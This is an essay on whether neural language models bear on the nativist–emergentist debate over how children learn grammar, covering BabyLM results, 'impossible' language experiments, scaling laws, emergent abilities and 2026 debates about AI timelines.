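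*The Bitter Lesson* sounds emergentist, and Sutton had studied psychology before helping to develop reinforcement learning, which draws on research into how animals learn from rewards. But the essay bases its case on the history of AI, so evidence that emergentists were wrong about children would not weaken it.

In interviews in 2023 and 2024, Amodei also traced the start of his belief in scaling to speech recognition. He described joining Ng's group at Baidu in 2014 and finding that larger networks, more data and longer training each improved the recogniser. At first he thought this might be peculiar to speech. Sutskever, whom he met soon afterwards, said that the models "just want to learn", and the results of the first GPT model persuaded Amodei that the pattern extended to language and perhaps much further.

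In 2020 Amodei co-wrote the OpenAI paper that measured how prediction error falls as language models, data and computing power grow. GPT-3 then continued the trend at a much larger size. Gwern calculated that if the trend held, up to a thousand times more computing power would cut GPT-3's error from 1.73 to about 1.24, but knew of nobody who could say which abilities this would bring.

These people may remember their changes of mind as more orderly than they were, but they do say what influenced them, and they mostly credit results. Gwern's account is especially informative because Gwern already knew the argument that perfect prediction of text would require understanding. Gwern considered it "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, since a network might need more text than exists or stop improving too early. Small recurrent networks that predicted characters, like the one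 from 2011, had been fun to train, but Gwern was not persuaded until GPT-3.

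## Language models trained on child-sized data

Nativists have made several claims about language, some stronger than others. A network that learns English from a large part of the internet may refute none of them, although the success of large language models seems to vindicate the emergentists' account.

### Three claims about what is inborn

In *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, the philosophers Ramsey and Stich (1990) asked what a hypothetical network would refute if it received roughly what a child hears and learned to judge new sentences as people do.

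A network that was trained on child-sized data and got new sentences right would confirm, rather than refute, what some researchers call minimal nativism, the claim that children have an inborn learning mechanism with a strong bias towards some grammars. Every learner needs an inductive bias, so such a network must have a suitable one.

Ramsey and Stich use "anti-empiricism" for the stronger claim that the bias goes beyond anything a good scientist would use, such as a preference for simple theories. Their example is "She told me three funny stories, but I didn't like the one about Max". English speakers know that "the one" can mean "the funny story". The linguists Norbert Hornstein and David Lightfoot described two comparably simple grammars, only one of which allows this reading, and doubted that every child hears anything that would decide between them. Without such evidence, a scientist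 could not tell which grammar was right. The imagined network would undermine this example, because it may not contain a grammar at all. But two equally simple networks could also fit the same speech and differ on other sentences. If training reliably produced the right one, it would be using more than simplicity, so the claim would remain open.

The strongest claim, rationalism, is that the bias is specific to language. A network could seriously weaken this claim, but only if its designers had given it no architecture or tuning specific to language and much the same network could also master very different tasks.

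Transformers come close to meeting these conditions, since similar designs also learn from photographs and protein sequences. But unlike Ramsey and Stich's network, large language models are not trained on the kind and amount of speech a child hears.

### The data gap

Children in the United States hear fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or at least 150,000 for every word such a child has heard. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the ratio in words is closer to 110,000. James McClelland has estimated the gap at about 100,000 times. A child would need about 1.5 million years to hear as much text as Llama 3 was trained on.

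For grammar, the fairer comparison is with a five-year-old, who already handles most sentences much as adults do. A child that age has heard perhaps 50 million words, which doubles the ratio.

The gap matters because the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about rare sentences. By Legate and Yang's count, a child might hear about 2,000 questions that show which verb to move. If such questions were equally common in a model's training text, 100,000 times as much language would contain 200 million of them. Wilcox and colleagues add that text from the web may well include linguistics textbooks, which print and explain the crucial examples.

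Some differences favour the child, who can look around, ask questions and get answers. If Zador is right that a network's training has to stand in for evolution as well as learning, part of the gap reflects what children get from their genes, though that inheritance isn't necessarily specific to language.

### Grammar from 10 or 100 million words

BabyLM, a competition held every year since 2023, removes the largest of these differences by limiting entrants' language models to 100 million words of training data in one track and 10 million in another. A little over half of the organisers' first corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, including conversations with children and film subtitles. The rest was text such as children's books and simplified Wikipedia articles.

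The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The sentences have to be closely matched because probability depends on much besides grammar. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", which contains rarer words.

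| Model | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the organisers' baselines, 2023 | 63% | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 81% | 86% |

Individual people score just under 90%. Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens, scores 84%. This suggests that a good design can make up for a 20,000-fold difference in data, at least on this test. Wilcox and colleagues, who organised the competition, conclude that networks can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized corpus.

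They also acknowledge that the networks don't learn the way people do. ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, went through its text hundreds of times, though later experiments showed that most of the benefit came in the first 20 passes. Both winners also trained by filling in missing words using the words on either side, whereas a listener has only the words so far. GPT-BERT combines this with ordinary next-word prediction. GPT-2, which works only from left to right, as Elman's networks did, gets 75% after training on 100 million words, and ELC-BERT does better with a tenth of the data.

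The training text is often not very childlike either. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, calculate that only about 19% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech. The model's developers had replaced two-thirds of the official corpus with educational web pages and text written by another language model.

In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes over the training data and retrained the previous winner under this limit as a baseline. No competition entry in the 100-million-word track beat that baseline on language tasks. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 58.4 for the best entry and 63.0 for the strongest baseline. In the smaller track, one entry did slightly better than the baselines, 58.3 against 57.3.

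That round also revived Jean Berko's test with invented verbs. Charpentier and colleagues compared how strongly models and people preferred "veeded", "ved" or "vode" as the past tense of "veed". The models' scores didn't change over the first 10 to 50 million words of training, counting repeats, and then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues wonder whether the models had moved from memorising or overgeneralising to true generalisation. This would resemble the way children say "goed", but nobody has yet checked what the models were doing before their scores rose.

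Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to the 2026 round (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The early results did not set a new record for grammar. The best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard in May was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). For the smaller track, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports July scores of 65.2% for the official GPT-2 and 71.7% for a version of GPT-BERT that mainly predicts the next word. The paper's own model scored 71.2% with 12 million weights, about a tenth as many as GPT-2.

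Edman and Fraser's model, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), led the multilingual track when they submitted it. They had a large language model summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with other changes, this raised the score by 11 points. The method is useful for engineers, but the result is weaker evidence about children, because a model trained on far more language than a child encounters reworked the text.

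### Childlike text and training order

The evidence is mixed on whether speech to children is especially good training material for these models, as one might expect if they learned as children do. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which introduced the multilingual corpus, cites a study in which speech to children gave no consistent advantage in English, French or German.

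*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared training on 10 million words of the 2026 competition text with training on the same amount of *Britannica*. The model trained on the competition text scored 7 points higher on BLiMP, but 22 points lower on a test of tracking the contents of several boxes as objects move between them. A second run gave similar differences of 8 and 17 points. The best training text therefore depends on what researchers want the model to learn.

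Bazin and colleagues infer from the mixed results that infants and language models learn in different ways. They may be right, but the results are weak evidence, because speech addressed to children may not be essential for human learners either. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, adults seldom speak directly to young children, who learn the language anyway.

Many BabyLM entrants tried training on simple text first, as in Elman's idea of starting small. This was the most popular approach in both 2023 and 2025. It produced only marginal gains in 2023, and in 2025 changes to the architecture or the training task worked better. Entrants have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical structure, but none of these has helped consistently.

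Adjusting training to the model's progress has worked better. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the smaller track, for example, concentrated on words the model still predicted poorly. A staged curriculum can also improve one skill while weakening another. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), this kind of curriculum slightly reduced BLiMP accuracy but added 8.5 points on a supplementary test, which covers skills including judging whether an answer fits its question. On the whole, Rohde and Plaut's doubts about starting small have held up with real text and much larger networks.

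### Rare constructions

BLiMP mostly covers grammar that appears in any large sample of English, whereas nativists base their argument on constructions that children seldom hear. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore, Tal Linzen, Robert Frank and Thomas McCoy tested the standard example, turning statements into questions. They trained transformers and recurrent networks on 9.6 million words from recordings of speech to children, and then trained them on that task.

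The test included statements such as "The dog that is barking can swim", for which moving the first auxiliary gives the wrong question. Both kinds of network predicted the words of child-directed speech well, but the questions they produced fitted this first-auxiliary rule better than the correct one. Yedetore and colleagues concluded that learning the correct rule from text alone requires stronger biases than standard networks have.

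More words of the same kind don't seem to solve the problem. Bazin and colleagues cite a 2026 test of constructions from the poverty-of-the-stimulus debate. GPT-2 scored 65% on it after training on 10 million words, where guessing would give 50%. On question formation, it hardly beat chance even with 50 million words, about as many as a five-year-old has heard.

Wilcox and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion, having found that models did about as well on the parts of BLiMP that bear on this debate, including question formation, as on the rest. The newer results probably deserve more weight, because BLiMP doesn't control for how common short sequences of words are, and a program that only counts such sequences does fairly well on some of BLiMP's test sets.

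Researchers also disagree about whether models tend to follow grammatical rules over superficial ones. To test this, they train a model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule, such as "the main verb ends in -ing", and a superficial one, such as "'the' comes before 'a'". They then test it on sentences that fit only one of the two. A score of 1 means that the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always follows the superficial one. Wilcox and colleagues give the 2023 winner 0.47 with 100 million words and 0.29 with 10 million, compared with 0.26 for Llama 2. Bazin and colleagues write that most entries, including the 10-million-word winner, favoured superficial rules. Even on the more favourable figures, the preference for grammar is far from reliable.

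Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir asked whether such failures are caused by the network or by its input. They looked at questions like "What did Selim sell and Ann buy?", in which "what" is the object of both verbs. English doesn't allow it to be the object of only one, as in "What did Selim sell and Ann buy the bike?" Networks trained on child-sized corpora didn't learn this properly. When they added more relevant sentences to the training text, one network improved considerably.

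This is good evidence for a premise of the nativist argument. The network could learn the pattern, but ordinary input of that size didn't contain enough evidence for it. The result does not establish what Ramsey and Stich call rationalism, because whatever children have beyond that input could be something other than grammar, such as an understanding of what people mean.

Some transformers do make the generalization that nativists thought impossible for a general learner. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained transformers on English-like text in which every verb came immediately after its subject. The text contained nothing like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", so the models could have learned that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. They still preferred "is" to "are" in such sentences. The sentence about the boys who chase the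 dog poses the same problem, and the models solved it without seeing an example. The text was much tidier than real conversation, though, which may be why these models succeeded where Yedetore's networks failed.

Language models have not yet refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Bazin and colleagues add that the models haven't shown inborn grammar to be necessary either. A model's failure shows only that one design didn't learn something from one corpus, and a better general-purpose design might learn it.

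### Recordings from one child

A corpus assembled from many families differs from what any one child hears. In the SAYCam project, three babies wore head-mounted cameras for a few hours a week, which gave researchers a sample of what each baby saw and heard.

Wentao Wang, Wai Keen Vong, Najoung Kim and Brenden Lake used the recordings of one of these children, made between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their 2023 paper, *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, takes its title from Elman's, and the results were similar. Networks trained on the transcripts grouped together nouns, transitive verbs, intransitive verbs, words for animals and words for clothing. They also learned some grammatical contrasts, such as the difference between "this cat" and the ungrammatical "these cat". Elman had written his sentences from templates, so it was unclear whether networks would learn similar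 structure from the fragments and repetitions of family speech.

Adding the video slightly improved the prediction of words, especially nouns and verbs, but hardly changed what the networks learned about language. BabyLM entrants have had similar trouble using pictures. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) announced a new corpus of text and images, but no entry that year beat the organisers' own models in the track that used the corpus.

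Pictures matter more for learning what words refer to. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Vong, Wang, Emin Orhan and Lake trained a network on 61 hours of the same child's recordings, about 1% of the child's waking life over the period. The network received some 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. Training made its codes for a frame and the accompanying utterance more similar, and its codes for mismatched pairs less similar.

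The researchers then gave it a word and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose correctly 62% of the time for 22 common words, when guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. The child's-eye network scored only about 35% over 64 words when tested with photographs of unfamiliar examples on plain backgrounds.

Plunkett's naming network had learned from clean pairs of pictures and names. Here the parents often talked about things the camera didn't show, and the network still connected some words with the right objects. It couldn't follow a speaker's gaze or work out their intention, abilities Tomasello considers essential. But it received written words instead of sound, and it mostly learned the names of common objects, while a typical two-year-old knows a few hundred words and can use them to ask for things.

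### "Impossible" languages

Chomsky instead argues that language models can't explain why human languages are as they are, because the models would just as readily learn languages that no human could acquire. This objection would apply even to a model that learned English perfectly from a child's input.

In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some versions and partly or wholly reversed them in others. In a subtler version, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural exactly four words after the verb. No known language has a grammatical rule that depends on counting words like this.

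The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than any of the altered versions. The shuffled texts are not very informative, because random shuffling makes text harder for anyone to predict. The counting rule is a better test because it leaves the text just as orderly. The advantage of ordinary English was smaller in that comparison.

Tests on other languages have given less clear results. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 12 languages from four families. It usually learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but it learned some altered languages more easily than some real ones. They also tested different orders for words such as "these", "three" and "big" around a noun. Some of these orders occur in the world's languages and others don't. The models' prediction error didn't differ between the two groups, but their performance on a test of generalisation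 did. Yang and colleagues concluded that the models share some human biases in a weaker form.

Imry Ziv and colleagues, including Lan, Chemla and Katzir, tested GPT-2 on a wider range of languages and alterations the same year. In most cases it learned the real and impossible versions equally easily, and no measure they tried reliably separated real languages from impossible ones. So Chomsky was wrong to suggest that these models have no relevant preferences, but the preferences are too weak and inconsistent to explain why human languages have the structure they do.

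The strength of the human preferences is surprisingly uncertain. Futrell and Mahowald found little experimental evidence that people can't learn the supposedly impossible rules. In a 2003 study, German speakers learned invented rules, such as putting the word for "not" in a fixed numbered position, as accurately as real rules of Italian and Japanese. The invented rules produced a different pattern of brain activity, perhaps because people learn them differently, or only because the participants had less practice with them. The participants already spoke a language, so the study can't show what an infant would do.

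### Giving a network a bias

If standard networks lack the right biases, researchers can try to supply them. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a way to do this with meta-learning, or learning to learn. Researchers write down a theory of which languages are likely and use it to generate many artificial ones. They train a network on these in turn, adjusting its starting weights so that it needs fewer examples to learn the next. The resulting starting weights bias the network towards languages that are likely under the theory.

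McCoy and colleagues first applied this in 2020 to the structure of syllables. They based their account of syllables on Optimality Theory, which Paul Smolensky had developed with Alan Prince, Pinker's ally in the past-tense dispute. A standard network needed 20,000 examples to learn a new syllable pattern. The prepared network needed 100, and it also handled words longer than any it had been trained on.

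In 2025 McCoy and Thomas Griffiths extended the method to sentences. They started from a Bayesian model, which assigns each possible language a probability in advance and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Such models learn from few examples but are impractically slow with real speech. The prepared network learned new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian model, and it could also learn from millions of words of speech to children. After training on that speech, it handled recursion, in which phrases contain phrases of the same kind, better than a standard network.

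The gain on ordinary English was modest, far smaller than the 200-fold saving with syllables. A theory that generates tidy artificial languages probably captures only a small part of what makes English learnable. It is also unclear whether the bias is specific to language, because recursion and repetition are useful in areas such as music and planning.

The method shows that using neural networks doesn't commit researchers to emergentism. Starting weights that already favour certain grammars are close to what *Rethinking Innateness* called inborn representations, the kind of innateness it considered least likely in the cortex. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that evolution produced such weights in people, but their network shows what such weights would be useful for.

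### What linguists make of language models

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Linguists had spent decades looking for the inborn principles that make grammar learnable, and engineers then built systems that learned grammar without such principles. Piantadosi also thought the models were better scientific theories in one respect, because they are precise enough to make a prediction about any sentence.

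Katzir replied that language models are poor theories of human language. In his view, they don't distinguish what is grammatical from what is likely, and they fail on constructions that people handle easily. Chomsky has also dismissed the models as a guide to human language, as has a group that includes the biologist Johan Bolhuis and the linguist Stephen Crain. Futrell and Mahowald find two main arguments in this literature. One is that the models differ so much from people, in design and in the amount of data they use, that their success is irrelevant. The other is that a network flexible enough to approximate anything doesn't explain language by approximating it. Ptolemy's system had the same defect, because enough circles moving on circles can reproduce any orbit.

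The Ptolemy argument resembles the dilemma that Prince and Pinker put to connectionists in 1988. The argument would be decisive if networks learned all patterns equally easily. Kallini's and Yang's results suggest that they don't, although Ziv's suggest that the differences in difficulty don't match those for humans very well.

Futrell and Mahowald respond to the charge of irrelevance by arguing that hard problems tend to have few solutions, so different systems that solve one may end up alike. Their best example is vision, where engineers trained networks to recognise objects and found that successive layers resembled successive stages of the primate visual system. Something similar may be true of language, since the internal states of language models help predict activity in the brain's language areas. But this argument is about what a system knows once it has learned, and a model could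 learn much the same grammar as a person while needing 100,000 times as much language to do so.

Futrell and Mahowald present language models as support for usage-based theories, but they don't share Piantadosi's view that the models make traditional linguistics obsolete. McCoy only partly accepts that the models support usage-based theories. The support is weakest when the models are trained on the most realistic data, as in Yedetore's experiment, and inborn structure is supposed to explain how children learn from such data.

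McCoy also points out that a network can embody a generative theory, one that explains language by formal structures and inborn predispositions. The syllable network did, except that it could learn the languages the theory ruled out if it had far more examples. McCoy suggests that the two traditions could agree on this point if "impossible" languages turn out to be very hard to learn.

Existing language models may have acquired biases of this kind by accident. Computer code is full of brackets inside brackets, and about 17% of Llama 3's training data was code. If training on code biases a model toward nested structure, as McCoy thinks possible, then its success with English is not due solely to learning from usage. Researchers could check this by training otherwise identical models with and without code and comparing how much English each one needs.

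## Whether learned language supports an expectation of general AI

Suppose the emergentists were right, and children do learn grammar through general-purpose mechanisms. To get from there to the expectation that general AI will arrive soon, someone has to add several more claims:

1. People acquire most of their abilities through general learning mechanisms.
2. Artificial neural networks are learners of a suitable kind.
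3. The available training data contain enough structure to learn from.
4. As networks and their training grow, their competence keeps increasing until it is fully general.
5. The necessary growth will happen soon.

The emergentists argued at length for the first claim, mostly for language. They also defended a version of the second, because they thought networks could model how children learn, but they admitted that their own networks lacked goals, social life and reasoning. For the third, they argued that speech contains more evidence about grammar than Chomsky supposed. That is little evidence of how well text covers everything else a general AI would need to know.

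They did not argue for the last two. Elman did find that networks learned more from larger samples, but the samples came from a tiny artificial language.

### People and machines

Nativists and empiricists used to argue about human and animal minds. The philosopher Robert Long has pointed out that their dispute now also arises over how to build artificial ones. The answer for people could differ from the answer for machines. People might need an inborn grammar while a machine manages without one, because it can read 100,000 times as much. Or people might learn everything by general mechanisms that engineers haven't yet reproduced.

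*5 myths about learning and innateness* (Marcus, 2022) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. A chimpanzee raised among people doesn't develop a human mind, so children must be born with learning mechanisms that chimpanzees lack. Marcus suspects that there are many such mechanisms, some general and some specialised, and that brain size is only part of the difference. If so, the fact that people learn something doesn't imply that a large enough network would learn it too, because the network may lack the mechanisms needed.

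The philosopher Cameron Buckner is more optimistic about networks. In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, he writes that both sides now agree that people learn most of their concepts, but disagree about how many concepts and learning systems are inborn and how specialised these are. A prey detector that responds only to flies and controls only the tongue is very specialised, whereas a memory that can store any experience is general.

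Marcus described empiricists as setting inborn knowledge to zero and leaving almost everything to experience. Buckner replies that this doesn't fit even Locke and Hume, who took inborn faculties such as memory and imagination for granted. They held only that the mind's first ideas come from the senses. Buckner calls this view origin empiricism, and thinks deep learning has made it considerably more plausible that rational thought can develop without inborn theories or concepts.

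This supports the first two claims but does little to support the fourth. If a mind needs memory and imagination as well as a general way of learning, engineers may have to design those faculties, and enlarging an existing network might never produce them. A moderate empiricist can therefore reject the scaling hypothesis.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best evidence that competence grows with size comes from scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted separate power laws for model size, data and computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a common form:

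L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the model's prediction error on new text, and C is the computing power used in training. L∞ is the error that would remain however large C became, because the next word is not always predictable. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from experiments, and α is often small for language models.

Suppose, for example, that the error is now 2.5, the floor is 1.5 and α is 0.1, so the avoidable error, which training can still remove, is 1.0. Multiplying the computing power by 1,024 halves the avoidable error, because 1,024^(−0.1) is one half, and the total falls to 2.0. Another factor of 1,024 lowers the total to 1.75. With about a million times as much computing power, developers have removed three-quarters of the avoidable error but only 30% of the total.

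So the gains are regular, but each takes more resources than the last. They also depend on enlarging the model and the data together. If the model is too small, more data mostly adds examples of patterns the model can't represent, which is probably what happened when Mikolov kept a network at 20 hidden units.

A scaling law is good evidence that learning hasn't stopped at the sizes tested, but we can't infer from it what a model will be able to do once its error has fallen from 2.5 to 2.0. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows how little a scaling law can imply about ability. It describes small transformers trained on random walks through a network of 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, where each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current point. Neither the links nor the walks contained any power law, yet the models' error followed one closely as the models or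 the data grew. A power law fitted the effect of more data about 24 times better than an exponential curve did, judged by average squared error.

A model can predict such a walk as well as possible just by learning which points are linked. The same smooth curve can therefore appear when there is nothing to understand beyond a long list of facts, so finding one for text isn't by itself a sign of growing intelligence.

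Gwern gives a reason to think text is different. A network could probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is the easier solution when there are few examples. But there are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, and a model trained on enough of them will predict better, and use less of its capacity, if it learns to add. Gwern also cites video game experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

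I find this persuasive for addition, where a short general method exists and examples are plentiful.

The case for expecting general AI from learned language is weaker for skills that people rarely write down in detail, such as calming an upset customer or backing a trailer into a garage.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Prediction error falls smoothly as language models grow, but some abilities seem not to improve as smoothly, which makes them harder to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects examples. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and adds that extrapolating a scaling law would not have directly predicted it. On some tests, models below a certain size did no better than guessing, while larger ones scored far above chance.

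Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make steady progress look like a sudden leap. When they switched to continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, which resembles the explanation for the spurt in Plunkett's naming network.

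Scoring methods may not fully explain why some abilities appear suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their prediction error instead of their size. They found that some abilities appeared only once the error had fallen to a certain level, even with continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that, during the training of small models, several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. These changes reveal more about the course of learning than about the effects of size.

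Both sides accept that larger models can do things that smaller ones can't. They disagree about how abruptly the abilities appear, which matters mainly for forecasting. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, researchers could predict when a model will pass a test by tracking a smooth measure, provided the test already exists. Researchers who accept Du and colleagues' account could instead predict when an ability will appear from a scaling law and the error level at which it emerges, but they usually find that level by training a model that reaches it. Neither method can show that abilities will keep growing until models reach general competence.

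The dispute gives a reason not to conclude too much from a failed test, since a model that scores zero may be close to passing.

### Mathematics in 2026

Forecasters recently made this mistake about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast on the site Metaculus was still for a resolution in the 2040s in July 2026, and for 2035 just before the proof appeared. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and announced it on 20 November.

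The proof was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list results from earlier in the year: the disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds more in October. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023.

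Nobody had written these proofs before, so they are strong evidence that models can go beyond the text they were trained on. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the point sarcastically in the title of a blog post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021.

Alpöge wrote of having the idea to combine two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and of guiding Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

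De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, which millions of lines of code don't. Mathematicians may be right to be dissatisfied, but this doesn't cast doubt on the system's ability to reason. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. That reservation bears more directly on general intelligence.

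Competence has grown enormously with scale, but very unevenly. The gap between mathematics and ordinary work is also wide. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

### Exposure, practice and tools

The mathematical results also don't show what exposure to text alone can achieve. Developers train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the multi-step abilities of recent reasoning models to large-scale reinforcement learning and to searching through possible solutions while answering. Models can also run programs, check proofs and work in teams.

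Credit is hard to divide because each stage depends on the one before. Suppose a model that has only learned to predict text solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward the successes and make them more common. If the model would succeed only once in a trillion attempts, there is practically nothing to reward. Exposure to text may therefore be essential even if most of the final improvement comes from practice. Researchers could learn more by adding reinforcement learning, tools and teamwork to the same trained model, separately and in combination.

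Some evidence about the first stage comes from Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, who compared public training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers had become better at filtering text and generating artificial text.

This supports the view that rich data matter, but it changes what "available data" means. The emergentists meant the speech that happens to surround a child, whereas researchers selected the texts in this comparison, and used machines to write some of them, to serve as good training material.

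Proof checkers are hand-written programs that apply exact rules to variables, which is the kind of operation that Marcus thought Elman's networks lacked. A checker can confirm a proof it did not help to find, but a system that practises with one is no longer learning from exposure alone.

### LeCun and Sutton

Some of the best-known critics of language models also believe strongly in learning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the networks used in image recognition, left Meta to found AMI, which builds "world models", systems meant to predict what will happen in the physical world. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

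In October 2026 LeCun told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would not come from language models. According to IT Home's *Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026), LeCun accepts that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but argues that most events in the world are much harder to predict than language. LeCun said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

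The proofs of 2026 don't refute this, since LeCun expects language models to be good at mathematics. A better reply is that the teenager's few hours come after about 17 years of seeing and moving, and after the long evolution that Zador emphasised. But LeCun could agree, because a world model is meant to give machines that kind of experience. The disagreement is over whether systems built around language models can acquire it too.

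In 2020, GPT-3 couldn't steer a robot, but Gwern thought that large models trained on raw data would provide an understanding of the world that other systems could build on. Some forecasts that bear on this question can soon be checked. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

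Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, said in a July 2026 speech that language models can't judge whether what they do is any good, because they have no goals and receive no rewards (reported in *The Father of Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, 2026). He argued that human data are reaching their limit and that AI should learn from its own actions and their results, as the game-playing program AlphaGo and the mathematical system AlphaProof did. An agent that learns this way produces new data as it improves.

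Sutton also said that current systems can't discover knowledge for themselves. The Navier–Stokes solution two months later made that claim untenable. The rest of the argument has held up better. Developers now reward language models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, so recent successes may owe much to the method Sutton recommends. In *A Conversation with Sutton* (Jin, 2026), Sutton was disappointed that the field had spent eight years concentrating on human data, but saw the arrival of AI agents as a chance to return to learning from experience.

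Sutton and Khurram Javed have now founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives Sutton's estimate that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. It also reports that both founders consider artificial training data "a big mistake", although such data helped to produce the progress that Patel and Han measured. The founders' criticism and Patel and Han's findings could both be right, because artificial text might make a model better at prediction without helping it to learn on the job. Patel, too, thinks that current models are less useful at work because their ability to learn is limited.

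Sutton's favourite example is a baby who explores a toy until there is nothing more to learn, then gets bored and moves on. He would like to give agents a similar internal reward for learning progress. Elman and his co-authors had regretted that their own networks were passive, so in this respect Sutton's programme is closer to what they wanted than language models are.

### Why some people expect it soon

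Short timelines depend on money, computing power and the pace of research, as Patel's change of mind illustrates. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030.

Patel argues that current models, though narrow, could help build more general ones. They are best at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and much of AI research consists of such problems, such as measuring whether a new training method reduces the error on unseen text. If AI can do this research as well as the best people, it could compress years of progress into one, and the resulting systems would be more general. As a sign that AI has begun to help, Patel cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

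One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't exploit. Patel replied that useful measures already exist, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and that improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. The transformer was originally designed for translation, and researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. These are good examples, but they don't show that improvements will spread to work whose quality is hard to measure, such as video editing.

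This argument doesn't depend on existing networks becoming fully general as they grow, because AI researchers, human or artificial, might discover a quite different design. Patel can therefore agree with much of what LeCun and Sutton say about current models and still expect superintelligence within a few years.

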